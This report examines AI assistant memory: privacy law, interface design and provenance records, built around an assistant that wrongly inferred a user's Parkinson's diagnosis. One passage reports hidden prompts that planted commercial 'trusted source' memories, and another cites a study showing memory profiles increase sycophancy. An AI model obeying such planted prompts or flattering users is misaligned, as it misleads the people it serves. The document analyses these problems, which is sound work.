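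Working memory raises a similar issue. At one extreme, an organisation keeps everything in a single store and relies on the agent to pick out what is relevant. At the other, it separates memory by purpose, by case within each purpose, and by user within each case. If Ana's employer used one agent for both sick leave and travel bookings, separation by purpose would stop what she told it about her health from affecting her hotel options. Separation by case could also have kept her chat with her private assistant about her father's illness apart from her holiday plans. But consumer assistants promise to carry details from one chat to another, so full separation would remove much of what they offer. The AEPD lets the organisation choose the degree of separation based on what it uses the data for.

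The AEPD is firmer about people's rights. Designers must plan from the start for access, correction, erasure, restriction (which limits what the organisation may do with data) and objection, wherever memory or access logs contain personal data. If Ana makes a request, the organisation's software must already have a way to find her entries. The suggested controls include a searchable catalogue of memory, expiry dates, checks for contradictions, a record of each item's origin and later changes, and a switch that turns off long-term storage. The AEPD distinguishes this switch from a prompt telling the model to ignore its stored memory, though Ana might reasonably mistake one for the other.

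### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, deals mostly with how companies build and use AI, and adds little for someone who wants to see stored data. Article 50 contains four duties and, according to the European Commission, has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Organisations that use AI must tell people when a system recognises their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits, and must label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest.

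None of these duties requires an assistant to disclose what it has stored about a user. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) indicate that one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough to tell people that they are talking to an AI. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and companions or systems that give health advice will probably need to repeat the notice. The Act doesn't require a similar notice telling people that the assistant stores information about them. The emotion rule doesn't cover a saved entry such as "Ana is anxious", which the model inferred from what she typed, because the rule applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data such as a voice or face.

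Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must rely on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and credit. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision then has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and it doesn't include a right to a copy of any stored data.

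Ana could use Article 86 if a recruiter rejected her based on the output of a high-risk system that had read her assistant's profile. It would not help with the walking routes, and it might not help with travel insurance, because Annex III names only life and health insurance. In a legal analysis, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right.

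The start dates weaken Article 86 further. The European Union's *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. The Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will also be exempt until their design changes significantly, and as worded, that exemption also covers Article 86.

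The transparency duties are further along, with enforcement formally starting in August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Older systems had until 2 December to start marking synthetic content, so all four duties applied in full by 5 December. The EU's AI Office generally supervises compliance with the Act for assistants that run on their provider's own model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. A complaint about the Parkinson's entry would still go to a data protection authority, because the AI Act does not change the GDPR. A separate omnibus proposal would amend the GDPR.

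### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) protects California residents and applies to for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as annual revenue above about $26.6 million. If Ana lived in Los Angeles, the CCPA's right to know would entitle her to the specific pieces of personal information the company had collected about her. She could also learn why the company collected it, which categories of sources it came from and which categories of third parties received it.

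California law is unusually clear that inferences can be personal information. The CCPA's definition includes those a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that the right to know covers inferences a business generates internally, even if it drew them from public information. The business doesn't have to reveal a trade secret such as its algorithm, but it can't treat every inference as a secret merely because an algorithm produced it. Ana can therefore request and receive the entry "Ana has Parkinson's disease", whether the company regards it as a fact or a guess.

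Ana can also ask the company to correct inaccurate information it maintains about her, which would cover the entry. Her right to deletion may not cover the diagnosis, because that right applies to information a business collected from the consumer, and the company could argue that it wrote the diagnosis itself. Health information counts as sensitive, but Ana would have to ask the company to limit its use. In the EU, the company would have needed her explicit consent before storing it.

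California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. From then on, they must notify people before using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, and explain on request how the technology reached its result. Significant decisions include those about financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare, but not those about travel insurance or walking routes.

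### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after Brexit and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In London, Ana would have much the same rights to a copy, correction and erasure, and her entry would still be special-category data. Under the Act, a company only has to make a "reasonable and proportionate" search when she asks for her data. That could matter for logs, where traces of one entry may be spread across several systems. UK courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

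Since February 2026, UK law has given companies more freedom to make significant decisions by software alone. Companies must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use special-category data, so an insurer could not freely automate a refusal based on Ana's supposed diagnosis. As in the EU, these rules do not apply to an ordinary answer that involves no such decision.

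The UK goes further than the EU on complaints. Since June 2026, controllers have had to make it easy for people to complain about how they handle personal data, acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, look into it without undue delay and report the outcome. Ana could complain without first identifying a significant decision. The duty comes close to providing the reasoned reply that contestability requires, though it doesn't guarantee a correction.

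### Duties by storage place

In this table, "no specific rule" means that only general principles such as fairness, accuracy and accountability apply. A regulator could still enforce them against a company, but Ana could not cite an article that specifically covers her request. "All three" means the EU, the UK and California.

| Duty | Saved entries and derived profiles | Past chats, connected files and email | Activity logs | Model weights |
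|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide a copy on request | All three | All three, with limits to protect other people | All three, if the company can link the log to a person | Disputed |
| Record the source when storing an item | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule for ordinary assistants; high-risk systems in the EU must log events from December 2027 | No specific rule |
| Disclose the source on request | EU and UK: any available information, if the data did not come from the person; California: categories of sources | Same | Same | Disputed |
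| Correct errors | All three | All three, though an accurate copy of a chat may need no correction | All three | Disputed |
| Delete on request | EU and UK: on certain grounds; California: doubtful for inferences | All three, with exceptions | All three, with exceptions such as security | Disputed |
| Tell the person each time the system writes or changes an item | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
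| Explain the effect on a significant automated decision | EU and UK; California from January 2027 | Same | Same | Same, as part of explaining the decision |
| Explain the effect on an ordinary answer | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

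## Showing people what is stored about them

The company that runs Ana's assistant decides what she will find in its settings. The page might contain the exact sentence "Ana has Parkinson's disease", a paragraph about staying active with a health condition, or nothing about health at all. The company also decides whether to tell her when the model writes the entry. These choices affect whether she can ask where a mistake came from or dispute it, because she has to notice it first.

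### A list of entries or a written summary

A list of saved entries puts each claim on its own line, so a user can check them one by one and may notice a new one if they have looked before. If the page shows the same words that the software copies into the model's input, the user reads the entries exactly as the model receives them.

*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 146 people in the United States who had wanted an AI assistant to forget something. Some had struggled to search long memory lists or to find the conversation they were worried about.

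A summary is quicker to read than a list, and it can make the connections between entries clearer. Separate notes about tremors, exercises and flat routes might each look harmless, but a paragraph combining them would show Ana that the assistant treats her as ill. However, a summary leaves things out, and she can't tell whether a missing claim is absent from the company's records or only from the summary. Paraphrase can also hide mistakes. "Interested in exercise for Parkinson's" is a fair description of Ana, so she probably wouldn't correct it, even if the original entry wrongly records that she has the disease.

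A company can deal with overload by organising the entries instead of hiding them. It could put a summary at the top and let Ana open the entries that each sentence summarises. It could also group entries by subject, as Claude does. OpenAI's older list of saved memories has search, sorting and a version history for some users.

ChatGPT and Claude have moved in opposite directions on whether to show users separate entries or a single summary. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in data that people exported from ChatGPT, notes that by September 2026 OpenAI had replaced the list of entries with a "Memory Summary" as the default. Users can see individual entries only if they switch back, where OpenAI offers that option. Switching also changes the memory system, so someone who wants the old list apparently has to give up the newer memory. Claude used to write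 a single synthesis of a user's chats and update it every 24 hours, and a small number of company accounts still have that version. For everyone else, Anthropic has replaced it with separate topics that users can open and edit, so a company can evidently show more than a summary even when the memory is large.

### Separating statements from inferences

Ana needs to see whether the model inferred an entry, as well as the entry's exact text. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a memory view distinguish inferred entries from others. The researchers gave 19 people an emotional-support companion called PAIR for 14 days. Participants completed 1,093 sessions, rating their emotions before and after the companion's guidance. The researchers also analysed logs and interviews.

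One participant felt that PAIR "relied too heavily on what I said in the onboarding session" and mistook occasional activities for regular habits. Another said PAIR still treated an event as current three days later, even after a correction. In the first case, as in Ana's, the system concluded too much from something true the person had said.

Quan and colleagues therefore suggest showing the source conversation and relevant dates for each entry. They also suggest distinguishing what the user explicitly said from what the system inferred, and temporary states from lasting preferences. Ana might then find the diagnosis under a heading like "What we concluded", where it would be hard to miss.

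These labels would also make checking quicker. By Dash and colleagues' figures, the average person with saved entries would need to read only about seven closely, because the other 25 or so repeat or paraphrase something the person said. But the labels would have to be reliable. A model that mistakes a question about tremor for a statement about Ana might also label the result as something she said. Checking the label against her original message would be safer than asking the model to label its own work.

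Quan and colleagues based their recommendation on interviews with adults aged 18 to 33 who were mostly familiar with AI, and didn't build or test this kind of page. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, after interviewing 12 disabled adults in the United States, aged 25 to 74, for about an hour each. Two participants had noticed an assistant infer their disability from what they wrote or uploaded. The researchers suggest showing such inferences and letting the person confirm, correct or discard them.

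### A settings page or a notice in the chat

A settings page helps only people who open it. Xu and colleagues tested this with 15 people, using a chat application preloaded with 12 saved memories and 8 earlier conversations. Each participant sent a prepared message about a sensitive situation, then imagined not wanting the assistant to retain it. Only three found the memory settings. Seven asked the chatbot to forget the information, two deleted the conversation, and the other three did something else or took no clear action.

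The application was a prototype, and participants controlled it remotely on a researcher's screen, which may have discouraged them from exploring. But they all used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an assistant not to keep something, so the average user would probably have less reason to look. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study, who inspects memory through developer tools, called the settings "quite buried" and wanted a single button for managing memory in each chat.

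A notice shown when a memory is saved reaches people while they still remember what they meant. Dash and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT screen from January 2026 in which a user mentions preferring work-life balance. The words "Updated saved memory" appear above the reply, along with the new entry and a link to manage memories. A notice like this would have shown Ana the false diagnosis seconds after her question about exercises, before it could affect any later answer.

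But people overlook notices too. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study, who had memory on, said they didn't really notice when the assistant saved something. If a notice appeared for every preference, users would soon ignore them. Notices also don't suit a derived profile that the system rewrites after the chat ends, because the user may not be there to read them.

Anthropic uses notices more selectively. If a user lets Claude save sensitive topics, which are off by default, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves something on one of them. Claude doesn't save this information on old versions of the mobile app, which can't display the notice. This is a good rule for sensitive data, because it prevents storage when the app can't notify the user.

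The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that Claude now saves information during a conversation, so users no longer have a pause at the end when they might decide the exchange isn't worth keeping. They can still turn memory off for a single chat, but only before sending the first message, and they might not know until the tenth that the conversation will involve their family's health.

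A system can also warn people before they send a message. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a panel inside a simulated ChatGPT with a warning, a tool for anonymising the message, shortcuts to the existing privacy controls, answers to common questions and a button to send the message anyway. Such a panel could make Ana reconsider mentioning her father, but it couldn't show her the false entry, because that entry doesn't exist until the model has read her message.

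### How much control people want

The people Taheri and colleagues interviewed reacted differently to seeing a record than to having to manage it. One of the designs the interviewer proposed was a control on each message for whether the assistant should remember it. Of the eight people who discussed that control, four declined it. One said it would be frustrating because they couldn't define in advance when a piece of information would be relevant. Another didn't want the assistant to remember them at all.

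Of the other four, one found the control helpful, and one thought the model might simply need better training. The remaining two instead wanted the button for each chat and a time limit after which the assistant would forget a project.

Five people discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer comes from, and all five liked it. One said they might be more willing to use memory if they could see which of their data the assistant would save. Another called being able to see and delete entries "a safety net". But one of the five also thought controls over what passes between chats would "probably be overwhelming", and said that sometimes "the less I know, the better".

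This modestly supports showing people a lot and asking them for few decisions. The researchers point out that their counts show the range of participants' experiences, not how common each one is. Participants were also reacting to the interviewer's ideas, and as a group they had a lot of experience with technology. People with less experience might want fewer controls, or they might need a visible record more because they wouldn't think to inspect memory in other ways.

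Xu and colleagues tried using standing rules to reduce the number of decisions. Their prototype, FENCE, lets users choose from 15 categories of information, such as health, finances and family, and keeps conversations in the chosen categories out of memory. A banner shows the detected category and what will happen to the conversation. All 15 participants used both FENCE and the ordinary version, in varying order. Twelve rated FENCE's memory behaviour as easier to understand, and the median score was 4.5 for FENCE and 3.5 for the ordinary version. The biggest improvement was in understanding why the system had or hadn't saved something.

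The rules didn't clearly reduce mental effort, because people also had to choose categories and decide on exceptions. Some participants thought excluding an entire conversation over one sensitive passage was too blunt. Another said the label "personal identifying" might make people think only of information about themselves. For Ana's chat, a banner reading "Health" would be correct but wouldn't show whether the system had correctly identified whose health she was asking about. Explanation by category works well for keeping information out of memory but is less useful for checking a specific claim already stored there.

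### What the products show

OpenAI and Anthropic both present memory as under users' control. A January 2026 OpenAI help page, reproduced by Dash and colleagues, told users "You're in control" because they could review and delete saved memories. In August, Anthropic announced that users "can see everything Claude remembers" and can change or remove any of it.

OpenAI's statement fitted the old list better than it fits the summary. OpenAI's current help page says that the summary doesn't necessarily include everything that memory can draw on. A detail may be missing because it is less relevant, because it is unsuitable for the summary, or because it comes from a source that isn't shown individually. The second reason is the most worrying for Ana. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable, and a company might prefer not to display a health condition. If her summary doesn't mention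 Parkinson's, she can't conclude that the entry is gone.

Users also can't always tell whether an entry they saved is still in use. In the OpenAI forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a member named chiemi_baba reported that ChatGPT could sometimes retrieve memories from February 2026 but no longer retrieved those from July 2025. Another member replied that OpenAI's page mentions recency and how often the user discusses a topic, but doesn't explain exactly how ChatGPT judges relevance. This is one person's experience and may have been a fault. Still, a page listing saved entries could easily mark which ones the software currently uses.

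Anthropic's claim is stronger, and so easier to prove wrong. It covers only Claude's memory topics, not other data the company may hold, such as usage logs. Company accounts are an exception even for the topics. If the account owner turns memory off for the whole organisation, Claude stops using the existing entries but doesn't delete them, and employees can't view or delete them in their settings until the owner turns memory back on.

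With Gemini, the information may be spread over several places. According to Xu and colleagues, Google's help pages direct users to their chats and connected apps. To remove a detail that came from an app, a user may have to delete the chat and also disconnect the app. Ana could read the neurologist's letter in her email, but the letter wouldn't show her what Gemini had inferred from it. Xu and colleagues report that Gemini's personalisation can draw on such inferences.

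The table compares the products as of late 2026. A dash marks an unresolved point, and "delete only" means the user can remove an item but not reword it.

| Product and storage place | Visible to the user? | Editable? | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: memory summary | In outline, possibly with details missing | Yes, by entering a correction | Yes |
| ChatGPT: older list of saved memories | Yes, entry by entry, if the user can switch to it | Yes, where OpenAI offers editing | No longer |
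| ChatGPT: past chats | Yes, in the chat history | Delete only | Yes |
| Claude: ordinary memory topics | Yes, topic by topic | Yes | Yes for personal accounts; varies for company accounts |
| Claude: sensitive topics | Yes, with a notice at each saving | Yes | No |
| Claude: past chats that Claude can search | Yes, in the chat history | Delete only | Yes, on paid plans |
| Gemini: past chats | Yes, in the chat history | Delete only | Yes |
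| Gemini: connected Google apps | The original items, in each app | In each app | No, the user connects them |
| Copilot: saved memories | – | – | Yes |
| Replika: memory | – | – | Yes |
| Meta AI: memory | Not applicable | Not applicable | Meta dropped the feature in 2026 |

The defaults for Copilot and Replika come from the audit by Jarin and colleagues, who also found that Meta AI had dropped its memory feature. Meta has since launched Muse, a personal agent that keeps information about its users over time, so the last row may soon be out of date.

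None of the answers in the second column shows that a view is complete. A company can show Ana everything in one store while keeping other data about her in another. Outsiders have to test for that, as Jarin and colleagues did.

### What people think the page shows

People also need some idea of what memory is before a page about it makes sense. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about ChatGPT's memory. Two researchers sorted the participants' answers into themes and found four common ideas of how ChatGPT's memory works.

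Some participants thought memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought the company trained the model on their chats, so the information became part of the model. A third group, often with more technical knowledge, imagined the system summarising chats or picking out points to keep, which is closest to what ChatGPT does. Many participants said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

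People who hold the first idea, that the assistant forgets everything when a chat ends, have no reason to open a memory page. Those who hold the second, that everything goes into the model, may think editing an entry is pointless. The second idea is partly right, since OpenAI may also train its models on personal chats. But memory is separate from training, so correcting an entry can change later answers even if the model has learned from the original chat.

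The interviews took place when memory was newer and many people hadn't encountered it. This is at most part of the explanation, because one of Taheri and colleagues' participants learned only during a 2026 interview that assistants keep memories. A short explanation on the page would help, with one sentence each on saved entries, past chats and training. It wouldn't reach people who never open the page, which is another reason to put notices in the chat.

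A visible record can also make people too confident. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. Some felt more in control of how their companion perceived them, while another was sure that the provider kept "a copy on their side of things". Both may be right, because changing what a companion remembers can change how it responds without removing everything the company holds. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot study in which people judged a chatbot with memory more favourably when they could see the memory and less favourably when they couldn't. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to show people some of what is stored, but a partial view might improve people's opinion of a product as much as a full one.

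### Shared accounts and devices

A page that gathers everything stored about Ana also makes it easy for anyone else who picks up her laptop to read it. Xu and colleagues treat such access as one of three main threats in their design, alongside unwanted storage and unwanted use of the information. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants, who uses a sibling's paid ChatGPT account, wanted control only over who could get into the account. The participant preferred the assistant to remember everything, as long as nobody else could reach it. The risk may be much greater for someone who lives with a controlling partner or depends on a carer to operate a device.

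Hiding the record from Ana would do little to protect her from such a person. Anyone using her account can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her, and stored facts can come up in answers even when nobody asks about them. A participant in Taheri and colleagues' study asked Gemini about going to dinner with a friend and was told that the plan didn't fit the participant's diet, which they had discussed with a separate persona. If Ana's flatmate asked her assistant to suggest a weekend walk, the reply might mention Parkinson's. Without a memory page, Ana would know less about what her flatmate might discover.

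Protecting the page would make more sense. The assistant could ask for a password or fingerprint before displaying sensitive entries, and could keep them collapsed until Ana opens them. Notices could mention a new health entry without displaying its contents. Taheri and colleagues tentatively suggest letting several people have separate identities within one account. FENCE goes further and deletes conversations in protected categories after 24 hours unless the user chooses a longer period or keeps them.

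Separate identities would also help with accuracy, because an assistant can mix up information about different people. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study, who did research for clients, found that the assistant had recorded them as working for organisations where they had never worked. The participant found such errors by periodically asking each assistant what information it had about them, and judged the answers to be about "90% right". The same kind of confusion put Ana's father in her record, although he had never used her account.

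### Regulating the interface itself

Companies have mostly been free to choose these designs and to change them later. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating the interface directly. It analyses 22 AI agent systems from research papers, commercial products and open-source projects, and identifies six design patterns that a law could require. One is memory that users can inspect and edit, including preferences and characteristics that the agent inferred.

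The proposal also says that developers shouldn't bury the page in a settings menu, and suggests regulating the number of clicks needed to reach it. The paper calls for a "minimum number of clicks", but the rule would clearly need to set a maximum. There are precedents for this level of detail. For example, marketing emails in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Canada must contain a one-click unsubscribe button.

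According to the companies' instructions, a ChatGPT user takes three steps to reach the memory page: Settings, Personalization, then Memory. A Claude user opens Settings, then "Your Claude", then "Manage", and needs a fourth step to read a topic. A limit of two clicks would force both companies to move the page. The GDPR already requires information for users to be "easily accessible", and a limit on clicks would give regulators a simple way to check that it is.

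A company could easily meet such a limit without helping Ana much. It could put a button beside every chat that opens a summary without her diagnosis. The limit also wouldn't have helped the seven participants in Xu and colleagues' test who asked the chatbot to forget something, since they were using the chat and not looking for a menu. A reply containing the stored entry and a link to edit it might be more useful to them than a shorter route through the settings. A better rule would cover what the page shows as well as how easy it is to reach. The page would have to show each entry in the words the system uses, or at least state that some entries were left out and let the user open them.

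Feng and colleagues recommend that regulation start with features that companies have little commercial incentive to provide. A basic memory page may not be one of these, because people like seeing what an assistant remembers and several companies already offer one. They still want to regulate such features, so that developers can't remove them for convenience, under market pressure or after a product test. OpenAI, for example, kept ChatGPT's memory page, but the default version now shows a summary instead of a list of individual entries. A law that required only a memory page would have allowed this change.

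Feng and colleagues have not shown that a legal requirement would improve people's understanding. They call for user tests to catch unintended effects and for independent evaluators to check that a required feature works as expected. For a memory page, an evaluator could plant a false entry like Ana's in a test account and measure how many people find it, how long they take, and whether they realise that the assistant inferred it.

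## Explaining where an entry came from and how it shaped an answer

When Ana asks why the assistant suggested a flat walking route, she may want to know why it has a note that she has Parkinson's disease, or whether that note affected the route. A company can explain where the note came from using its own records, if it kept any. Explaining the note's effect is harder, because a language model doesn't keep a list of reasons that someone could look up afterwards. People often confuse these two explanations. An assistant could show Ana the exact message the note came from without explaining whether the note affected the route. It could also list the note as a source for the route without revealing that the model had only guessed she has Parkinson's.

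### A provenance record for Ana's entry

The eight fields below would explain an entry's origin and let Ana follow what happened to it. The dates and uses are invented.

| Field | What it records | Ana's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The exact words that the software copies into the model's input | "Ana has Parkinson's disease" |
| Source | The conversation and message behind the entry | Message 11 of a chat about Parkinson's: "Which exercises help with a morning tremor?" |
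| Date | When the system wrote the entry and last changed it | 3 March 2026, no changes since |
| Stated or inferred | Whether the person made this claim | Inferred |
| Person concerned | Whom the claim describes | Ana |
| Purpose | Why the company keeps it | Personalising answers |
| Later uses | When and for what the software used it | 9 June 2026, a question about walking holidays |
| Expiry | When the system will delete it or ask about it again | None |

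Ana can find the mistake just by comparing the first two rows. The entry lists her as having a disease, but in the message it came from, she asked about exercises and didn't mention who has the tremor. An auditor who had never met her could find the mistake too, because the link leads to a chat that begins with her father's diagnosis.

The other rows show different problems, such as a diagnosis with no expiry date. Software could also act on the record before anyone reads it, for example by holding back any health entry marked as inferred until the person confirms it.

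The text, source, date and later uses are the more reliable fields, because ordinary software can fill them in as it handles the messages and assembles the model's input. Deciding whether an entry is an inference, and whom it concerns, takes judgement, and the model may get that wrong too. The source link is the most important field, because a person can use it to check the others. Providing it should be feasible for saved entries, since Dash and colleagues could trace them from exported data alone.

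However, the triggering message may not be enough. Ana mentioned her father ten messages earlier, so a record that quoted only message 11 would show that the diagnosis was unsupported but not whose it was. The link should open the message within the conversation.

Derived profiles need a longer record because one sentence may draw on a dozen chats, and the software would have to keep all those links each time it rewrote the sentence. Some sources will themselves be earlier entries. The record for Ana's supposed limited mobility, for example, should list both her reply about flat routes and the Parkinson's entry that led to those routes. Otherwise the new entry looks like independent evidence that she is ill, when it is partly a consequence of the original mistake.

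The source of an entry may not be the user. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, reports that Microsoft researchers found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant memories in AI assistants. The companies had hidden the prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Anyone who clicked one also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. In a memory list, "trusts this clinic's advice" would look like something Ana had said about herself. A source field naming the clinic's web page would show where the entry really came from.

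### The cost of keeping the link

Some memory designs already keep links to the original conversations because the links make answers more accurate. *JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each conversation into short cards averaging fewer than 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Each card has fields for its subject, the fact, the date of the event, its status and its kind, and the software separately stores a link to the source conversation. When a question seems to need more detail than the cards contain, the software follows the link and adds the original conversation to the model's input.

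The researchers tested this on 500 questions about long chat histories. Accuracy was 74.4% when the model used only the cards and 83.4% when the software could also follow links. On the 56 questions about something the assistant itself had written, accuracy rose from 32% to 95%, partly because the system makes its cards only from what the user wrote. These gains still give companies a commercial reason to keep links that would also help people check their data.

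JustMem might have avoided Ana's error. Its instructions require every card to have an explicit subject and forbid unsupported inferences. The model also processes the whole conversation at once, so its input would include both the father's diagnosis and the question about tremor. But the cards have no field for whether a claim was stated or inferred. A link also leads to an entire conversation, so Ana would have to search it for the relevant message.

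The link only works while the company keeps the conversation, which can contain more personal information than the entry. The chat behind the false entry "Ana has Parkinson's disease", for example, might include her father's medication and her worries about caring for him. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the links add to the privacy risk and call for protecting the source conversations as well as the cards.

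If Ana deletes the chat, the company has to either break the link or keep a copy of something she wanted to remove. As a compromise, the company could store a short quotation beside the entry and delete the quotation along with the chat, leaving only the date and a note that the source is gone. Ana should know before she deletes the chat that she would lose her best evidence that the entry is wrong.

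The list of later uses could itself become a privacy risk, because a row for every answer that drew on the entry could build up a record of what Ana has asked about her health, travel and work. The company could limit this risk by recording only the date and general topic of each use and deleting old rows after a few months. The AEPD similarly advises keeping the content of requests out of shared logs.

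### What a list of sources can tell Ana

The software that copies remembered items into the model's input can also keep a list of them and display it under the answer. ChatGPT has had such a feature, called Sources, since May 2026. According to OpenAI, the list can include past chats, saved memories, files, connected emails and custom instructions (standing guidance written by the user). From the list, users may be able to open an item, correct or delete a saved memory, delete a chat, or mark an item as relevant or not.

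An important advantage of this over a settings page is that Ana would find the false entry directly below the odd answer, when she has a reason to wonder about it.

But OpenAI warns that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". For instance, an entry can affect an answer indirectly when ChatGPT uses remembered details to refine a web search. A search for walking holidays might become one for easy walking holidays, and the results would then favour flat routes before the model began its answer. A derived profile is also hard to list as a source. If it is in the input of every chat, as in Willison's experiment, a "memory summary" label under every answer would be accurate but useless.

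An item can also appear in the list of retrieved items without having affected the answer. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models don't reliably use relevant text when it competes with distracting material. Or the entry may have pointed towards an answer that Ana would have received anyway, such as flat routes when she asks about walks in the Netherlands. The list is still useful for finding false entries, because it shows what was available to the model.

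Asking the model is no more reliable. If Ana types "Did you suggest this because of my health?", the model will generate a plausible reply the same way it generates everything else. The reply may be correct, as it apparently was when Willison asked about the Half Moon Bay sign, but Ana can't tell from the reply alone whether it is.

OpenAI leaves Sources out of conversations that users share by link. This protects Ana if she sends her holiday plans to friends. If she wanted to show a regulator what had shaped the plans, she would need to take a screenshot.

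### Asking again without the entry

A stronger test is to ask the same question with and without the entry in memory, keeping everything else the same. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the tester has to repeat the question many times under each condition. It also helps to decide in advance what to count, such as answers that recommend only flat routes, and to give the counting to someone who doesn't know which answers were generated with the entry in memory. Alternating between the two conditions means that a model update partway through the test will affect both.

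Suppose the assistant recommends only flat routes in 14 of 20 runs with Ana's entry and in 5 of 20 runs without it. These numbers are invented. The rates are 70% and 25%, a difference of 45 percentage points. The usual formula gives the uncertainty of that difference:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.141

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 28 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 17 to 73 points. A method better suited to small samples gives about 14 to 66. Both intervals exclude zero, which is good evidence that the entry makes flat routes more common, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 150 runs on each side.

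The test doesn't prove that the entry caused the answer Ana received in June, because some answers recommended only flat routes even without it. If the true rates are 70% with the entry and 25% without it, and the entry never makes a flat route less likely, then 25 of every 70 flat-only answers would have occurred anyway. The entry would have caused the other 45, or about 64%. Ana could reasonably conclude that it probably caused her flat route, provided the company hadn't changed the model since.

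If removing the saved entry changed nothing, the result would be even harder to interpret, because the derived profile might contain the same claim or the later entry about limited mobility might have the same effect. The tester would have to remove all three together and then restore them one at a time. It would also help to replace the saved entry with "Ana's father has Parkinson's disease", which is what the system should have stored. Comparing the answers would show how much the mistake itself had changed them.

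Ana can run a rough version herself. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create or update memories, and users can choose before starting one whether it uses their existing memories. She could ask about walking holidays 20 times with her memories and 20 times without. But the unpersonalised option switches off all her memories, custom instructions and plugins together, so if the answers differed, she wouldn't know whether the Parkinson's entry was the reason.

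The company could explain the answer much better by removing one entry from a copy of her memory and comparing the answers generated with and without it. Generating 40 extra answers for every reply would be wasteful, but it seems reasonable when someone disputes an entry or an auditor checks a product. The Court of Justice suggested a similar comparison for credit scores in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

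### Evidence that memory changes answers

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison of this kind in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. Over two weeks, 38 students at US colleges sent an average of 90 queries each to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini. The researchers then had a model condense each student's conversations into a memory profile.

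They gave five models ten requests for personal advice, based on Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a version of "Was I wrong?". Each model answered three times with every student's profile, and 38 times per request with no profile. GPT-4o then checked whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong. On a sample of 300 answers, its judgments matched the majority judgment of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

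Without a profile, 30% of answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user. Adding a profile raised that share by an estimated 45 percentage points. The estimated increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, from 36%, and 16 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, from 73%. OpenAI's newer GPT 5.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change, so giving a model a memory doesn't always have this effect.

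The full conversations had much less effect than the profiles on Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, with increases of 12, 2 and 4 points. This is surprising because a profile contains less information than the conversations it summarises. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profiles, may have mattered more than the information about the students. If so, deleting individual entries might do little to make an assistant less flattering. Anyone testing Ana's entry should therefore use the same instruction with and without the entry, to avoid confusing the effects of the two.

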